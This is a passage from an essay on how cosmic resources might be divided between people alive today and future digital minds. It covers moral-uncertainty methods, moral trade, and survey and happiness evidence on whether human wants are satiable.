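Even on a person-affecting view, the surplus could disappear if living people want enormous numbers of children or copies of themselves. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people making a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They argue that societies would surely restrict this, because otherwise a few enthusiastic parents could bankrupt any welfare system. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to create a new mind should first set aside enough to support it. A living person could then still have a huge family, but would have to provide for it out of their own share.

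### Epsilon-magnanimity

A small share for living people can be a good policy even if there is no surplus. Epsilon-magnanimity, named after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small positive number, extends such shares to many other satiable values. It could cover community projects, works of art and help for wild animals as well as a basic income for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues give three reasons for giving everyone alive a generous share of cosmic resources. Many people with a stake in the future would prefer it, especially those whose modest wants now go unmet only because resources are scarce. It is also a prudent response to uncertainty about which moral claims are correct. And people who want to be generous, or at least not "a complete jerk", have reason to make sure it happens.

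None of these reasons would persuade a ruler who controlled everything, felt no moral doubt and didn't care about anyone else. Bostrom and colleagues see two ways to avoid this problem. Many people with different values could each have some influence over the future, or anyone who became extremely powerful could be at least slightly generous.

They think avoiding zero generosity matters much more than raising the average. If a poor state gives away 0.1% of its output instead of nothing, few people will notice. If an extremely rich state does the same, it might give everyone in the world an excellent life. They also describe a government that cares mostly about people who want cheap meat and only a little about farm animals. While the country is poor, it may allow factory farming. Once the country is rich enough, even slight concern for animals will lead the government to act, which it would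 never do if it had no concern for them.

With a logarithmic utility function, moving from bare subsistence to a 0.1% share of all the stars gives people 75.9 units of utility, and increasing the share to 10% adds only 4.6 more. Raising the probability that people receive the smaller share from 90% to 100% adds 7.6 units of expected utility, so it does more good than making the share a hundred times larger.

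Tiny fractions for many values can still add up. If a thousand different values each received 0.01% of the endowment, the total would be a tenth of it. People would have to agree on which values qualify, or on a limit for their combined share.

Epsilon-magnanimity also applies only to values that others have little objection to apart from the resources they use. A community that wants a planet where everybody speaks Latin would probably qualify, because others would mind only the loss of the planet. Someone who wants to torture digital minds on a private moon would not, however few resources that took. Greater wealth can settle disputes over resources, but not disputes in which one side wants something to exist and the other wants it to exist nowhere. New technology sometimes helps with these, and Bostrom and colleagues expect that convincing meat substitutes could give people the food they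 like without harming animals.

### Keeping to the division

Living people could also lose their share after everyone has agreed to it. A guaranteed income would be especially fragile if digital minds could claim it too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that rapid copying of digital minds could exhaust the money, and that an equal payment to everyone might then fall below what a human needs to survive. Paying humans more could look like discrimination, but *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that many welfare states already pay extra to disabled people because their needs are greater. A fixed share of resources would avoid some of this problem, since new claimants would not automatically reduce it.

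Even a fixed share would be vulnerable to violence and changes of government. Bostrom and Shulman warn that wars, revolutions and seizures of property might continue at their historical rate, but measured in digital time. For minds that run a thousand times faster than ours, a century passes in about five weeks, so a human living 80 years would have to survive 800 centuries of digital history. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security would require an extremely stable peace.

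They suggest that rival parties could jointly build AI systems to enforce their agreements permanently. Each party would need enough skill to check that the other had not hidden a flaw in the system. If one side lacked that skill but could still build a working enforcer, it could do so itself and let the more capable side inspect it.

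## Theories of compromise between moral views

Someone has to choose the terms of any division, even a perfectly enforced one. A single decision-maker, such as a government or the designers of a powerful AI system, might be free to set the terms but unsure which moral view is right. Or several parties might each be confident in their own view and powerful enough that the others need their agreement.

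Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, notes that parties to a trade can refuse any offer worse than what would happen without a deal, while a person weighing up moral views in private has no such fallback. Politics may impose a further requirement. Barrett and Schmidt (2021), in *Moral uncertainty and public justification*, contrast theories of what an uncertain individual ought to do with the principle that a state may act only in ways it can justify to all reasonable people. On that principle, a government that was 99% sure of the total view would still have to justify its plans for space to reasonable citizens who reject that view.

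### One decision-maker who is unsure

The simplest rule is to follow whichever view seems most probable, but it never leads to a compromise. Someone who is 51% confident in the total view and 49% confident in a person-affecting view would give everything to super-beneficiaries. If the two numbers were reversed, they would give everything to living people.

Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, raise several objections to following the moral view one finds most likely. If someone's belief is spread over many views, their favourite may have a credence of only 10%, and following it could mean doing something they are 90% sure is much worse than an alternative. The answer can also depend on how they count views. Suppose someone has 60% credence in the total view and 40% in a person-affecting view. If they split the total view into a version based on pleasure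 and one based on satisfied desires, with 30% each, the person-affecting view becomes the favourite, although they have not changed their mind.

The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses at length. An option's choiceworthiness is how good a choice it is on a particular moral view. For each option, the decision-maker multiplies its choiceworthiness on each view by their credence in that view and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. People reason similarly when they insure a house against a fire that will probably never happen.

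As an example, we can score Shulman and Bostrom's three policies under each moral view, with 0 for the worst and 1 for the best.

| Policy | Total view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| A: everything to living people | 0 | 1 |
| B: everything to super-beneficiaries | 1 | 0 |
| C: 0.01% to living people, the rest to super-beneficiaries | 0.9999 | 0.9 |

If p is the decision-maker's credence in the total view and the rest is in the person-affecting view, policy B scores p and policy C scores 0.9999p + 0.9(1 − p). C scores higher than B unless p exceeds about 99.99%, and higher than A if p is above about 9%. For someone evenly split between the two views, C scores about 0.95, while A and B each score 0.5.

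A decision-maker who can choose any share might not settle on 0.01%. If living people's utility is logarithmic, a share s of the endowment gives them 1 + ln(s)/82.8 of their maximum, and the best share is (1 − p)/(82.8p), where p is the decision-maker's credence in the total view. That is 1.2% for someone evenly split and 0.012% for someone 99% sure of the total view. If utility is 1 − 1/c, even the evenly split decision-maker would give living people only about 2,000 stars in total, which would still give each person about 550 times the sunlight that falls on Earth.

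### Putting moral views on one scale

These results depend heavily on scoring both views from 0 to 1. Greaves and Ord illustrate the problem with two populations, one of four people with a welfare of 50 each and one of 16 people with 25 each. The larger population is better on the total view, by 400 to 200, but worse on the average view, by 25 to 50. Someone with equal credence in both views might average these numbers and choose the larger population. But they could equally well multiply the average view's scores by a million first. That wouldn't change how the view ranks or compares outcomes, but the smaller population would then win.

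One solution is to look for something the views agree on. The total view and a person-affecting view both value benefits to people who already exist, so we could let a unit of welfare for a living person count equally on both. The two views then differ only over whether benefits to other people also count.

With this method, a large enough future outweighs everything else. Greaves and Ord imagine humanity settling 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each, with a tenth of Earth's population on each planet and half the quality of life. To launch the project, living people must accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. The gain on the total view is 100 million times the loss on the person-affecting view, so anyone whose credence in the total view is above about 1 in 100 million should launch the project.

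The same method would rule out a generous share for living people. On the logarithmic utility function, 0.01% of the endowment gives 8.3 billion people a combined 6 × 10^11 units of utility. The same resources could support 3 × 10^41 new people with one unit each. Giving the share to living people would be justified only if the decision-maker's credence in the total view were below about 1 in 5 × 10^29, a credence nobody could sensibly claim. On the 0-to-1 scale, it was justified up to a credence of 99.99%.

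MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, objects to comparing moral views on a scale set by the best and worst possible outcomes, because a view's weight then depends on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Anyone using such a scale would have had to reduce the weight of unbounded views, which place no upper limit on value, by a factor of more than a billion in decisions about, say, a fixed number of lives. MacAskill finds this absurd, because learning that more is possible should not make those views irrelevant.

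Another option is to equalise how widely each view's scores vary across possible outcomes. If every split of the endowment between living people and super-beneficiaries is equally likely, living people usually get a large share, and with logarithmic utility they are almost equally happy with any large share. The person-affecting scores therefore vary little, and equalising the variation scales them up about 24-fold. Policy C then beats B unless credence in the total view exceeds 99.9995%.

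But a different list of outcomes can reverse this. MacAskill considers futures ranging from the worst feasible to the best, and finds that the method puts more at stake between extinction and the best future on an unbounded view than on a bounded one. Greaves and Ord point out that using only the options at hand makes the scale shift from one decision to the next, while a list of all possible options is hard to define. MacAskill declines to draw strong conclusions about how to compare views, and there is still no agreed method that would show the 0.01% concession to be right.

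### When tiny credences dominate

Philosophers call a decision method fanatical if a view that someone thinks very unlikely can determine their choice merely because the stakes would be so high if it were true. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises maximising expected choiceworthiness on this ground and proposes alternatives. In an example by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger promises you any reward you name in exchange for your wallet. However little you trust the mugger, a large enough promised reward gives handing over the wallet the highest expected value.

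Greaves and Ord agree that something has gone wrong in such cases, but they think their conclusion about settling space is more like buying insurance. The total view has serious defenders, and Greaves and Ord suggest that an honest enquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in it. They add that most people don't find settling space repugnant.

That second point is less helpful to someone who wants to deny living people a share. Leaving eight billion people with nothing so that more efficient minds can use the resources strikes most people as repugnant. Greaves and Ord accept that repugnant conclusions can be a reason to modify a method, at least for extremely low probabilities and extremely high stakes. But a 1% credence in the total view is not extremely low, so such a narrow modification might not rescue the concession.

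### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009) proposed another way to handle moral uncertainty, which he developed with Ord and described as a kind of metaphor. In an imaginary parliament, each moral view has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the decision-maker does what they decide. Under simple majority rule, a view with 51% of the delegates would always get its way. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) therefore favour proportional chances voting, in which a proposal with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of being adopted.

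This voting rule gives the delegates a reason to compromise. If they fail to agree, the vote becomes a winner-take-all lottery between policies A and B, so both groups do better under policy C whenever the total view has between 10% and 99.99% of the delegates. Each group compares C only with its own chances in the lottery, so nobody has to compare units of value across the two views.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, model the negotiation with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard tool from economics. With two equally strong parties, it selects the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. If the lottery is the fallback and living people's utility is logarithmic, equal credence in the two views gives living people a share of about 1.3%, very close to the 1.2% that expected choiceworthiness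 produced on the 0-to-1 scale. The similarity fits the published version's conclusion that expected choiceworthiness, with scales set by the structure of the views, also does much of what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt hoped bargaining would do. They leave open which approach is better.

If A and B were the only options, with no compromise available, bargaining would oddly favor a coin toss. The toss would maximize the product of the gains, even though it could only lead to A or B. This would hold however much was at stake on each view. Ignoring the stakes prevents fanaticism, but many people would want to take differences in stakes into account.

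A related approach gives each view control over part of the decision-maker's resources. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, describes agents who represent different moral theories, receive resources in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in each theory, and then bargain. In an example from the Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a donor torn between global health and the long-term future might give 60% of their donations to health charities because they have 60% credence in the view that favours those charities.

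An impartialist would lose a lot if space were divided like this. Someone with equal credence in the two views would start by assigning living people half of the endowment, 5,000 times as much as policy C gives them. If utility is logarithmic, this would raise theirs from 89% of its maximum to 99%. Most of the benefit of compromise would have to come from the bargaining afterwards, in which the agent for living people could trade many distant galaxies for something they valued more.

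### Whether 0.01% is a small loss

All of these methods measure the concession as a fraction of the endowment. On Bostrom's figure of 10^58 possible digital lives, conceding 0.01% means giving up 10^54 lives, or about 10^44 for every person now alive. If each of those lives would matter as much as ours, it seems irrelevant that 9,999 times as many people would still get to live. Häggström makes the same objection to the Milky Way preserve, on a smaller scale.

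One reply, as with the preserve, is that a concession can make opponents less likely to block everything else. For an impartialist with a 50% chance of getting the whole endowment, conceding 0.01% of it is worthwhile if that raises the chance of getting the rest above 50.005%. This threshold doesn't depend on how many lives space could support, because a higher estimate raises the value of the conceded share and of the improved chance by the same factor.

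Impartialists who follow Bostrom in putting safety before speed already accept large absolute losses for this kind of reason. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, so on the same estimate, spending a year on safety checks means losing more than 10^48 lives. Anyone who rejects the concession only because 10^54 is an enormous number would need to explain why losing 10^48 is acceptable.

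That comparison does not help if the impartialist has nothing to gain. A ruler certain of the total view and in complete control of space would lose 10^54 lives by giving living people a share, and would get no better chance at the rest. The argument that the missing people will never exist, and so cannot complain, would not persuade such a ruler either, because it assumes the person-affecting view.

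A better reply draws on a distinction that Greaves and Ord emphasise. The total view, as they use the term, ranks outcomes but does not imply that anyone must always bring about the best one. An impartialist can therefore agree that the world would be better with the extra 10^54 lives and still think it would be wrong to take everything from people already alive. An impartialist who gives this reply still accepts that the loss is enormous. The reply works only for impartialists who accept limits on what people may do for the greater good, so it would not persuade a strict utilitarian with unlimited power.

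### Moral trade

When several parties have power, they can compromise without agreeing about morality. Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to donate 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each gives up something fairly minor for something they consider much more important.

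Moral trade can work even between direct opponents. Ord imagines two colleagues who are about to donate $1,000 each to opposite sides of a campaign over gun control. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. Rival groups could gain in a similar way by spending resources on things they both value instead of on fighting over space.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, applies moral trade to the whole cosmic endowment. In its example, most people have fairly ordinary moral views and would be almost completely satisfied with a "common-sense utopia", a society with plenty of what people now want and without the worst flaws of ours. A smaller group accepts total utilitarianism. The majority could build its utopia in the Milky Way while the utilitarians settled all the other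 accessible galaxies, and each group would get a future very close to the best it could imagine. *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, describes a more modest version in which environmentalists control Earth and utilitarians spread to distant galaxies.

The result resembles the preserve Bostrom described in 2014, except that the groups reach the division by bargaining. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such a bargain might be possible even if one group were much smaller than the other.

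Suppose the majority and the utilitarians each start with half of every galaxy. The majority has little use for anything beyond the Milky Way, so it can offer its half of all the other galaxies in exchange for the utilitarians' half of the Milky Way. The majority then has the whole Milky Way. The utilitarians give up half a galaxy and gain almost 10 billion galaxies' worth of resources, which nearly doubles what they have.

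Both groups would also benefit if the majority sold far less, so they would have a lot to bargain over, and Ord observes that hard bargaining can use up much of the potential gain. Trust could be a problem too. Victoria has to believe that Paul would not have become a vegetarian anyway, and the majority would want to know whether the utilitarians had always intended to leave the Milky Way alone. Paying people to change their behaviour can tempt others to behave badly in the hope of payment. In negotiations over space, a group might pretend to want distant galaxies so that it could demand more for giving them up.

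Even an honest trade is guaranteed to be an improvement only by the standards of those who make it. For example, minds that did not exist yet would have no say in how the galaxies were divided.

### Why two linear views have less to trade

The Milky Way division works because one side's wants are satiable. Policy C achieves 99.99% of the total view's ideal and 90% of living people's ideal, which add up to about 190%. If both sides instead had linear preferences and incompatible plans for the same galaxies, the two percentages would add up to 100% however they divided the endowment, and any gain for one side would be an equal loss for the other.

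Parties with linear preferences also have less reason to avoid a gamble. To them, half of the galaxies for certain is worth as much as a 50% chance of all of them. They would still prefer to settle if fighting would destroy resources, but otherwise a peaceful division is worth no more to them than a coin toss for everything. People with satiable wants have more reason to prefer the division, since they would lose far more by losing the toss than they would gain by winning it.

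Moorhouse and MacAskill mention some exceptions. One group might want star systems with habitable planets, while another would be happy with any matter it could use. Groups might also differ in how patient they are or how they feel about risk. Sometimes the same resources can serve both sides. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

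Compromise is less likely if each side has a very specific idea of the best use of resources. Two groups of utilitarians who want to produce as much pleasure as possible may disagree about which kind of mind feels the most, and then each will regard the other's galaxies as nearly wasted. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who both want to spend resources on worship, but of different gods. Either would probably find it easier to trade with an environmentalist.

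For an impartialist, rivals with linear preferences could therefore be a much bigger problem than living people who want lavish estates. Some of those rivals might want to collect galaxies or fill them with shrines to themselves. The essay's rough guess is that if one person in N has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with approximately linear preferences. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would be only about 1% of those competing for the bulk of the endowment. With equal bargaining power, they would get about 1% of it and their rivals about 99%. The 0.01% needed to satisfy living people is trivial by comparison.

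### When to strike the bargain

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people with quasilinear utility may be easy to satisfy before they become rich and hard to satisfy afterwards. Such people get quickly diminishing returns from some goods and constant returns from others. While they still lack the goods they care about most, a small share of resources can give them most of what they want. Once they have those goods, they want only more of the goods with constant returns, so a small share does little to satisfy them.

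For example, suppose someone assigns 99 points to a lavish life, which reserving 0.01% of cosmic resources for living people would fully provide. They assign one more point to their group controlling the rest of the cosmos, or a proportionate fraction for controlling part of it. If they have no guarantee of a lavish life yet, they should accept the 0.01% share unless their group has more than a 99% chance of winning everything.

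Now suppose they already have the lavish life and would keep it whatever happened. The impartialists offer their group another 0.01% of the endowment if it gives up its claim to the rest. Their values are the same as before, but refusing now means giving up only 0.0001 points, so they should turn the offer down if the group has more than a 0.01% chance of winning everything.

An impartialist therefore has a strong reason to negotiate early, while people still greatly value the promise of a lavish life. The parties could trade claims to future resources before anyone has reached another star, much as companies sign contracts for goods that do not exist yet. MacAskill adds that people do not yet know what they would value after long reflection. They might be willing to commit now to a fair process for deciding, whereas people who had finished reflecting would know which process favoured them.

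That ignorance also makes early bargaining risky. People might sign away galaxies that they would later have good reason to want, and if they regret it, the agreement may be hard to keep in force. An early bargain would also reflect who held power at the time. If only a handful of people did, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn, the best moral views might not be represented.

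## Surveys and spending data on whether wants have a limit

Any bargain over space, early or late, depends on how much of it living people want for themselves, and we can't determine that from utility functions alone. Psychologists and economists have collected some evidence by asking people how much money they want and by comparing happiness at different incomes. The spending of the very rich is another clue.

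### How much people say they want

The psychologists Paul Bain and Renata Bongiorno asked 7,860 people in 33 countries to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and choose how much money they would want in it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Most people don’t actually want to be millionaires* (2022).

Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* why the question took the form of a lottery. People who have to name a sum may think about the long hours, risky investments or crimes it would take to get it. Bain and Bongiorno therefore offered a choice of eight imaginary lotteries with equal chances of winning. The prizes started at $10,000 and rose tenfold each time to $100 billion, enough at the time to make the winner the richest person in the world. They predicted that people with unlimited wants would always choose the $100 billion.

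Under 25% of people picked the top prize, with the share ranging from 8% to 39% between countries, according to Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*. *So you want to be very rich*, from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, reports that in 86% of countries most people chose about $10 million or less. In Argentina, India and Russia, about $1 million was enough for roughly half of people. Most Americans, however, wanted at least $100 million.

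Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*, describes answers that peaked between $1 million and $10 million and then declined, with very few people choosing $1 billion. The number of people rose again at $100 billion, which 32% of Americans chose. People therefore seem to fall into two groups, those who have a sum in mind that would be enough and those who want as much as they can get.

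Satisfying the first group would take a small share of the available resources. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* notes that $1 million comes to $25,000 a year for a 38-year-old who lives to 78, so $10 million comes to $250,000 a year. Paying that to 8.3 billion people would cost about $2.1 quadrillion a year, or 25 times the world economy of 2017. If energy use grew by the same factor, it would equal about 0.3% of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

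Even the top prize of $100 billion is small by cosmic standards. Spread over 40 years, it is $2.5 billion a year, which corresponds to about 600 million watts at today's ratio of energy to economic output. One person's equal share of the Sun's output is more than 70 million times that. The study therefore cannot show whether people who chose the top prize would have stopped at some larger amount, or what that amount would be.

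How much this matters depends on how those people's utility grows with resources. Suppose a quarter of humanity has unlimited wants and a 0.01% share of the cosmic endowment fully satisfies everyone else. If that quarter has logarithmic utility, the same share gives them 89% of their maximum, and humanity's average is 97%. If their utility is linear, they get almost nothing of what they want, and the average falls to 75%, well below the 90% that Shulman and Bostrom suggested.

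Some of those who chose $100 billion may not have wanted it for themselves. They were more likely than other respondents to say they would use the money to tackle social problems, though most still named a use that would benefit themselves. When Bain and Bongiorno asked about values, this group reported caring no more about others' welfare than the other respondents did.

The modest answers are also hard to interpret. A bigger prize cost nothing extra and carried the same odds, and winners could have given away whatever they did not need. People who chose $10 million may have thought that a huge fortune would bring trouble, or may have taken the question to be about how much they needed rather than how much they would accept. None of them had to turn down a real $100 billion, so someone who tells a researcher that $10 million is enough might choose differently if a government were distributing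 galaxies.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Bain and Bongiorno ran the lottery question twice, first with about 2,000 people and then with nearly 6,000 from a wider range of countries. Reynolds reports similar results both times. Their later work tested the same idea with different data. The economist Richard Easterlin had used an American survey, run between 1975 and 1991, that asked people which of ten goods they had and which they wanted. The list included a second car, travel and a vacation home. He concluded that people wanted about two more goods than they had, however much their incomes rose.

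*Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2024) analyzed the full dataset of 11,865 people. About a third already had everything on the list that they wanted, and people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average. Bain says that Easterlin had used selected subsets of the data, such as people in one age range in a particular year, and had sometimes used education as a stand-in for income.

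Bain also reports that economists who reviewed the new paper objected that ten goods cannot cover everything a person might want. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Easterlin's conclusion. But the survey also asked whether people wanted a lot of money, which could buy things not on the list, and only about half said they did.

### Income and happiness

What people say they want may differ from what would make their lives better. Much of the research on that question responds to a 2010 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton. They analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup poll that asked Americans yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had felt a lot of enjoyment or worry the day before. People with higher incomes reported better moods, but only up to about $75,000 a year. Their ratings of their lives as a whole kept rising beyond that.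 The $75,000 figure is only the midpoint of an income band that ran from $60,000 to $90,000, according to *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023).

A decade later, Matthew Killingsworth found no such threshold in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021). He used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed Americans how they felt at random moments of the day, and collected more than 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average mood rose linearly with the logarithm of household income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

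Killingsworth suspected that the yes-or-no questions had hidden this. Even in the lowest income group, more than 70% of the answers about positive feelings were at the top of the earlier scale, so richer people had little room to score higher.

Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the smartphone data, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and found that both patterns were real. Among the least happy 15% or so of people at each income level, mood improved with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all beyond that. They suggested that money does not relieve the miseries left at that point, such as bereavement and clinical depression. For most other people mood kept rising, and among the happiest it rose faster above $100,000 than below. A generous share of the cosmos might therefore do little for some of the people who are worst off, unless it also funded the development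 of new treatments.

The effect of income is small throughout. On a 100-point scale, median happiness was only about five points higher in households earning $250,000 than in those earning $15,000. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as the weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache.

Other researchers still find a plateau. *Income and emotional well-being* (2024), a later paper with the same main title, puts it at around $200,000 a year for both happier and unhappier people. *Human Wellbeing and Machine Learning* (2022) used algorithms that assume no particular curve and found that well-being stopped rising above about €50,000 in Germany and £40,000 in the United Kingdom. It found no such limit in the American data, where the highest income band was $100,000. Some evidence points the other way. *Economic development and emotional well-being*,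 which followed 33 European countries over time, links economic growth to better moods as well as greater life satisfaction, and suggests that poor measures of mood may explain earlier weak results.

### Millionaires and lottery winners

Only 1.2% of Killingsworth's 2021 sample had household incomes above $500,000, so he looked for data on much richer people. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), he compared the life satisfaction of ordinary earners with that of two wealthy groups, one of 2,129 people and one of 49. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, one group consisted of millionaires from around the world and the other came from the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans. People on low incomes averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale, while the wealthy groups averaged close to 6. The gap in life satisfaction between the wealthy and people on middle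 incomes was nearly three times as large as the gap between people on middle and low incomes.

That is more than a logarithmic curve would predict. If middle incomes are four times low incomes, a gap three times as large requires multiplying income by four three more times, or by 64. Starting from $75,000, that is nearly $5 million a year, far more than a typical millionaire makes. Either life satisfaction rises faster than the logarithm of income at high incomes, or the wealthy groups differed from everyone else in ways that had little to do with money.

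Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, in *The Happiness of Millionaires*, found a weaker pattern among more than 4,000 millionaires. Richer millionaires were happier than poorer ones only if they had more than $8 million in one sample or $10 million in the other, and the differences were modest. Those who had earned their money were also moderately happier than those who had inherited it, and a share of the cosmos would be more like an inheritance.

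None of these comparisons proves that money causes happiness. Happier people may find it easier to earn money, and some of the benefit may come from being richer than others. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) found that income rank predicted well-being better than income itself in 80% of the 109 countries studied. An equal grant to everyone would not improve anyone's rank.

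Lottery winners provide better evidence about cause because chance decides who gets the money. *We tend to think money can't buy lasting life satisfaction* (James, 2026) describes a study that followed Swedish winners for up to two decades. Large prizes produced a lasting rise in life satisfaction but had a much smaller effect on day-to-day mood. A lottery prize is also the closest thing in these studies to an unearned share of cosmic resources, although the winners' neighbours would get such a share too.

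### Why the logarithm has no ceiling

Killingsworth found that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, or W = a + b ln y, where W is well-being, y is income, and a and b are constants. An extra dollar therefore adds about b/y to well-being, which is ten times as much for someone on $20,000 as for someone on $200,000. Some people take the result to mean that people never get tired of money, and others that extra money soon becomes worthless, but both readings miss part of it.

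Returns to income diminish but never reach zero, and the total has no ceiling, as with the logarithmic utility function. Killingsworth points out that going from $20,000 to $60,000 is associated with the same improvement in well-being as going from $60,000 to $180,000. Each step triples income, so the next ends at $540,000 and the tenth at about $1.2 billion.

*The Price of Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) reports that average happiness fits this line almost perfectly from $10,000 to over $500,000. However, a curve with a ceiling could look almost the same over that range. The value of a 0.01% share changes greatly if the exponent η is slightly below or above 1, its value for the logarithm. But if one income is three times another, an η of 0.9 would make the line only about 12% steeper at the higher income, and an η of 1.1 only about 10% shallower.

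The joint reanalysis could not reliably detect differences that small. At the 35th percentile of happiness, for example, the slope was 1.26 below $100,000 and 1.21 above it. The standard errors (the typical size of chance error in such estimates) are about 15% and 24% of those slopes. Averages over the whole sample are more precise, but a slight bias in who took part or how they used the scale could also shift the slope by 10%.

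People also differ. In the 2021 study, mood rose over four times as steeply with income among people who considered money important as among people who did not. There might therefore be a large group who would be content with a modest share and a smaller group who would not, which a single curve for all of humanity would not show. The lottery study is consistent with this.

### What billionaires do with their money

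Moorhouse and MacAskill consider what people do when they have far more than they can easily spend. In principle, great wealth should make people generous, because their wants for themselves usually have steeply diminishing returns, while their wish to do good does not. Beyond some point, a person should value giving a dollar away more than keeping it.

They doubt that the very rich behave this way. Their essay for Forethought puts the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion. A 5% return after inflation would provide $800 billion a year without reducing the principal. Billionaires give away around $50 billion a year by the essay's estimate, or about 6% of that income.

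The arithmetic is correct, at 6.25% before rounding, but the income is assumed. The fraction would be about 10% with a 3% return and about 4% with an 8% return. The figure for giving is also uncertain because many gifts are private, but doubling it would raise the fraction only to 12.5%. Giving of $50 billion a year is about 0.3% of wealth.

If there are about 3,000 billionaires, the average one earns a return of about $267 million a year and gives away $17 million. Suppose such a person valued their own consumption logarithmically and giving linearly, and found an extra dollar of either equally attractive once they were consuming $10 million a year. They would give away everything above that, or 96% of their income. Most billionaires evidently don't have these preferences, at least not yet.

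They probably keep much of the other 94% invested rather than spend it on themselves. Some owners may plan to give it away later, or believe their companies do more good than charities would. A founder who sells shares could also lose control of the company. Others may want to leave a fortune to their children, stay ahead of their rivals, or keep what they have. Taxes also take part of the return.

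Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the figure as weak evidence that people will not spend a much larger fraction on altruism as they get richer. The figure also suggests that people can run out of things they want to buy and still keep the rest of their wealth, so someone with no use for a second galaxy might still refuse to give it up.

But billionaires are a poor sample of humanity. Many of them became billionaires because they kept building up wealth long after most people would have stopped. In most countries, the typical person in the lottery study wanted $10 million or less. Dividing galaxies before anyone owned one would also be less demanding than philanthropy, because nobody would have to give away something they already had.

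### From household incomes to galaxies

The richest households in Killingsworth's main sample had about 50 times the income of the poorest. Going from today's average energy use to a 0.01% share of the cosmic endowment would multiply a person's resources by about 4 × 10^30, which is roughly 102 doublings.

The data from $15,000 to $250,000 cover only about four doublings of income, and the five-point difference in happiness amounts to about 1.2 points per doubling. If energy is a fair stand-in for income and the same pattern continued, 102 doublings would add about 125 points on a 100-point scale. The straight line must therefore bend somewhere before people reach such a share, at least in what they report.

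That does not prove that well-being itself has a limit. People who owned 24 million stars might use "very good" for experiences that nobody can have today, and describe an ordinary happy life of the 2020s as fairly bad. They could then report the same number as before while being much better off. Or they might have got used to their wealth and feel no better than we do. Answers on a bounded scale cannot distinguish these possibilities.

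All of these studies also measure desire for what money can buy now. A person who thinks $10 million would pay for an ideal life is thinking of houses, travel and free time, and might name a much larger sum if it could also buy another thousand years of youth. The wants people already have can also change within a generation. In the American survey that Bain and Bongiorno reanalysed, the proportion who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, and collecting a 0.01% share would take far longer than that.

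## Experiments and theory on goods valued for rank

Some people might be dissatisfied with a share of any size because they want to have more than others. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people have whatever their neighbours own, from relative needs, which they have only if meeting them makes them feel superior to their neighbours. Keynes expected living standards in advanced countries to rise four- to eightfold within a century, which might be enough to meet everyone's absolute needs. But he thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living.

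The economist Fred Hirsch developed the idea in his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Donald Hirsch, in *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*, quotes the book's definition, which covers goods that are "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense" and goods that get worse as more people use them. Economic growth cannot end these shortages. For example, the encyclopedia entry *positional economy* notes that not everyone can be president of the company, however productive it becomes. Fred Hirsch's definition is broader than Keynes's relative needs, since it also includes a quiet beach or an irreplaceable planet that someone loves for its own sake.

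*Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank 2005) describes what happens when people compete for rank in some goods but not in others. Frank asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. He reports that most people choose the smaller house, but that most would rather have four weeks of holiday while others have six than two weeks while others have one. People therefore work too much and spend too much on housing, and nobody gains rank because everyone does the same, which Frank compares to an arms race.

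Envy only partly explains why people care about rank. Frank notes that an American family that falls behind its community's spending on housing may have to send its children to a below-average school. Cosmic wealth could remove some of the penalties for falling behind by giving every child an excellent education, but it could not give everyone the most admired house.

### Why growth cannot satisfy a wish for rank

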